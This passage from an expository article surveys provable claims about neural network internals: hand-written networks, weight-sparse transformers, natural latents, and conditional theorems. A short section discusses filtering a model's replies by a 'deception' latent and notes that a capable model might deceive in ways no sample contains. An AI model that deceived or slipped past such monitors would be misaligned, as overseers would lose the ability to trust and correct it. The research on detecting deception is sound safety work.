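| Distances in a maze | Grids of any size, for up to 1.39 million steps | 80 local configurations | Under 1 second |

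The card checksum shows why the proofs are so short. The rule doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 if the result is above 9, adds everything up, and accepts the number if the total is divisible by 10. For 16 digits, the total is a whole number from 0 to 144. The network's hidden neurons depend only on this total, so 145 cases cover all $10^{16}$ card numbers.

Rounding causes no trouble either. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic represents every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly. Most of the networks use small whole numbers or short binary fractions as weights, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that their sums never exceed this limit, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The proofs also predict failures. The shortest-path network is exact up to a distance of 4,096, and on a path with steps of length 5 it first failed at step 820, as predicted.

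To measure what proof adds to testing, researchers altered single weights and compared the proofs with random tests. Of the 567 alterations that made a network incorrect, tests on 20,000 inputs missed 42.

These networks meet all four needs, but they contain no learned features. Training might not have produced some of them, since a network trained by gradient descent on 10 million card numbers did no better than chance. The project also did not certify any transformer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler when only the rule is needed, and that proving a network meets a wrong specification is just as easy as proving it meets a correct one. They suggest using such networks as exact parts of a larger learned model, or as test cases with known answers for interpretability methods.

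### Networks trained with few connections

Weight-sparse transformers are a compromise, because they learn from data but under a constraint that keeps their circuits small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such models on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

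One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit that does this has nine connections. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the prediction. "The string opened with a double quotation mark" is an exact condition on a text, so the content is formal even though the network learned it.

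The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. A proof would have to bound what the other 32 contribute, along with whatever else reaches the output. That is much less to bound than in an ordinary transformer, where nearly every neuron connects to everything. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining nonzero weights can be understood individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

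Another circuit shows why the domain matters. To predict whether one bracket or two should close a list, the network seems to measure how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 200 tokens they give 0.01, which may fall below the threshold for "nested". Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would therefore cause errors. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. A theorem that this part of the network tracks nesting depth could hold only for texts up to a certain length.

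Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never reach the frontier. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between the two, and changes to a feature in the sparse model had the expected effect in the ordinary one. They propose training such paired sparse models on a narrow set of texts, such as ones that involve deception, as evidence in a safety case. Applying a theorem about the sparse model to the ordinary one would also require a bound on how closely the two match.

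### Concepts with a statistical definition

"Temperature" is a useful concept partly because of its statistics. Any sizeable part of a gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once we know the temperature, one part tells us almost nothing more about another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn these two properties into a definition. (A "latent" in their title is any unobserved variable in a statistical model, rather than a component of an SAE.) A variable $\Lambda$ is natural for two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ if

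$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0 \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

where $H(\Lambda \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains once we know $X$.

Their theorem is about two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may use different variables, both of which satisfy mediation. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

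The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Given the value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. Alice's variable is a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, so given Bob's value it is independent of itself and must be constant. Bob's value therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, if every variable that satisfies mediation determines Alice's, then $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable is then a function of each alone, which is redundancy.

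If mediation fails by $\varepsilon_1$ bits and redundancy by $\varepsilon_2$ bits, the theorem still limits the remaining uncertainty to at most $\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2$ bits. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. So the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits, roughly the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads 98.4% of the time.

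This comes closer than anything else to a theorem that a network's concept matches a human one, because it needs no definition of the concept in words. Applying it to a pedestrian latent requires choosing two observations, such as successive video frames, and a distribution over pairs of them. The latent's value should be recoverable from either frame, which is plausible unless the pedestrian is hidden in one of them. Mediation is harder to satisfy because the frames also share the weather, the buildings and the parked cars, so they remain strongly dependent even when we know that both contain a pedestrian.

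Half of the theorem still holds without it. If the latent satisfies redundancy, then any variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation determines the latent. But Bob is now a person. His variable would have to account for everything the two frames have in common, and his predictions would have to match the network's. Nobody has a formal model of a person that would let us check either condition. Even if we could confirm both, the theorem would only guarantee that *some* function of his variable gives the latent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that finding out which words refer to which variables remains hard work.

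### Pedestrians and deception again

For concepts without a formal or statistical definition, a theorem can still be conditional. Suppose that $R$ is a region of activations at some layer, and that a verifier proves that the car brakes for every activation in $R$. Suppose also that in 99.9% of images with a pedestrian, drawn from a distribution $D$, the activation lies in $R$. Then

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,\text{the car brakes} \mid \text{pedestrian}\,] \ge 0.999$$

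The proof covers the layers after $R$ and relies on the assumption for everything before them. We can test the assumption separately. If 3,000 random images of pedestrians from $D$ all fall in a region that we fixed beforehand, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of pedestrian images from $D$ do. This result may not hold if the car drives somewhere that $D$ doesn't represent.

To make the same argument for deception, one would assume that latent $j$ is above 2 whenever the model deceives someone, and prove that a filter stops every reply for which latent $j$ is above 2. The conclusion would depend almost entirely on the assumption, which is much harder to test than the one about pedestrians. People can recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, but a sample of known deceptions leaves out the ones nobody detected. A capable model might also deceive in ways that no sample contains. The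 conditional theorem is still useful because it shows exactly which assumption the system's safety depends on.

### Do the provable cases matter?

One could reasonably doubt that proofs about internal structure will be useful. People worry about deception and hidden goals, but those concepts allow only conditional theorems. The complete proofs concern card numbers, mazes and unimportant tokens. When a task has a specification, an ordinary program is usually enough. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparse training wouldn't help much either.

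However, much of what language models do involves exact concepts, since code and arithmetic are full of them. Proof can catch errors in such tasks that testing misses, as the altered weights that passed 20,000 tests illustrate. Some safety claims also don't depend on a disputed concept. An AI agent acts partly by issuing commands, and "the command deletes this database" can be defined exactly, whatever the model's reasons for issuing it. A proof that some component can't make the model issue that command on a given set of inputs would be useful even if the component had no label.

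This second view seems right about relations between parts, but too optimistic about the rest. A list of forbidden commands will be incomplete, just as "every obstacle within 10 metres" is an incomplete substitute for "pedestrian", but a verifier can use it as a condition. The obstacle is the length of the proof for a large model. Better methods might shorten it, but it is harder to see how they alone could supply a definition of deception.

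| Structure | Defined unit | Formal content | Formal domain | Short derivation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board states in Othello-GPT | Yes, as probe directions | Yes | Yes, random legal games | Missing | Good target, especially with one layer |
| Numbers in language models | Yes, as a fitted helix | Yes | Yes, for one fixed prompt | Brute force is enough | Provable for the prompt, not for ordinary text |
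| Properties of the weights | Yes | None needed | Every possible activation | Yes | Proved for real models, with little practical effect |
| Relations between parts | Yes | Yes, if the output is formal | Small regions | Only in small networks | Most promising for safety |
| Networks written from a specification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proved, but nothing in them is learned |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Yes | Yes, for simple code | Texts of limited length | Plausible | Good target, at a high cost in computing |
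| Natural latents | Yes, once somebody picks a feature | Yes, a statistical condition | Needs a known distribution | Yes for the general theorem | Hard to apply without a formal model of people |
| "Pedestrian", "deception" | Yes | Only through a proxy | Only through samples | Sometimes, for the proxy | Conditional theorems only |
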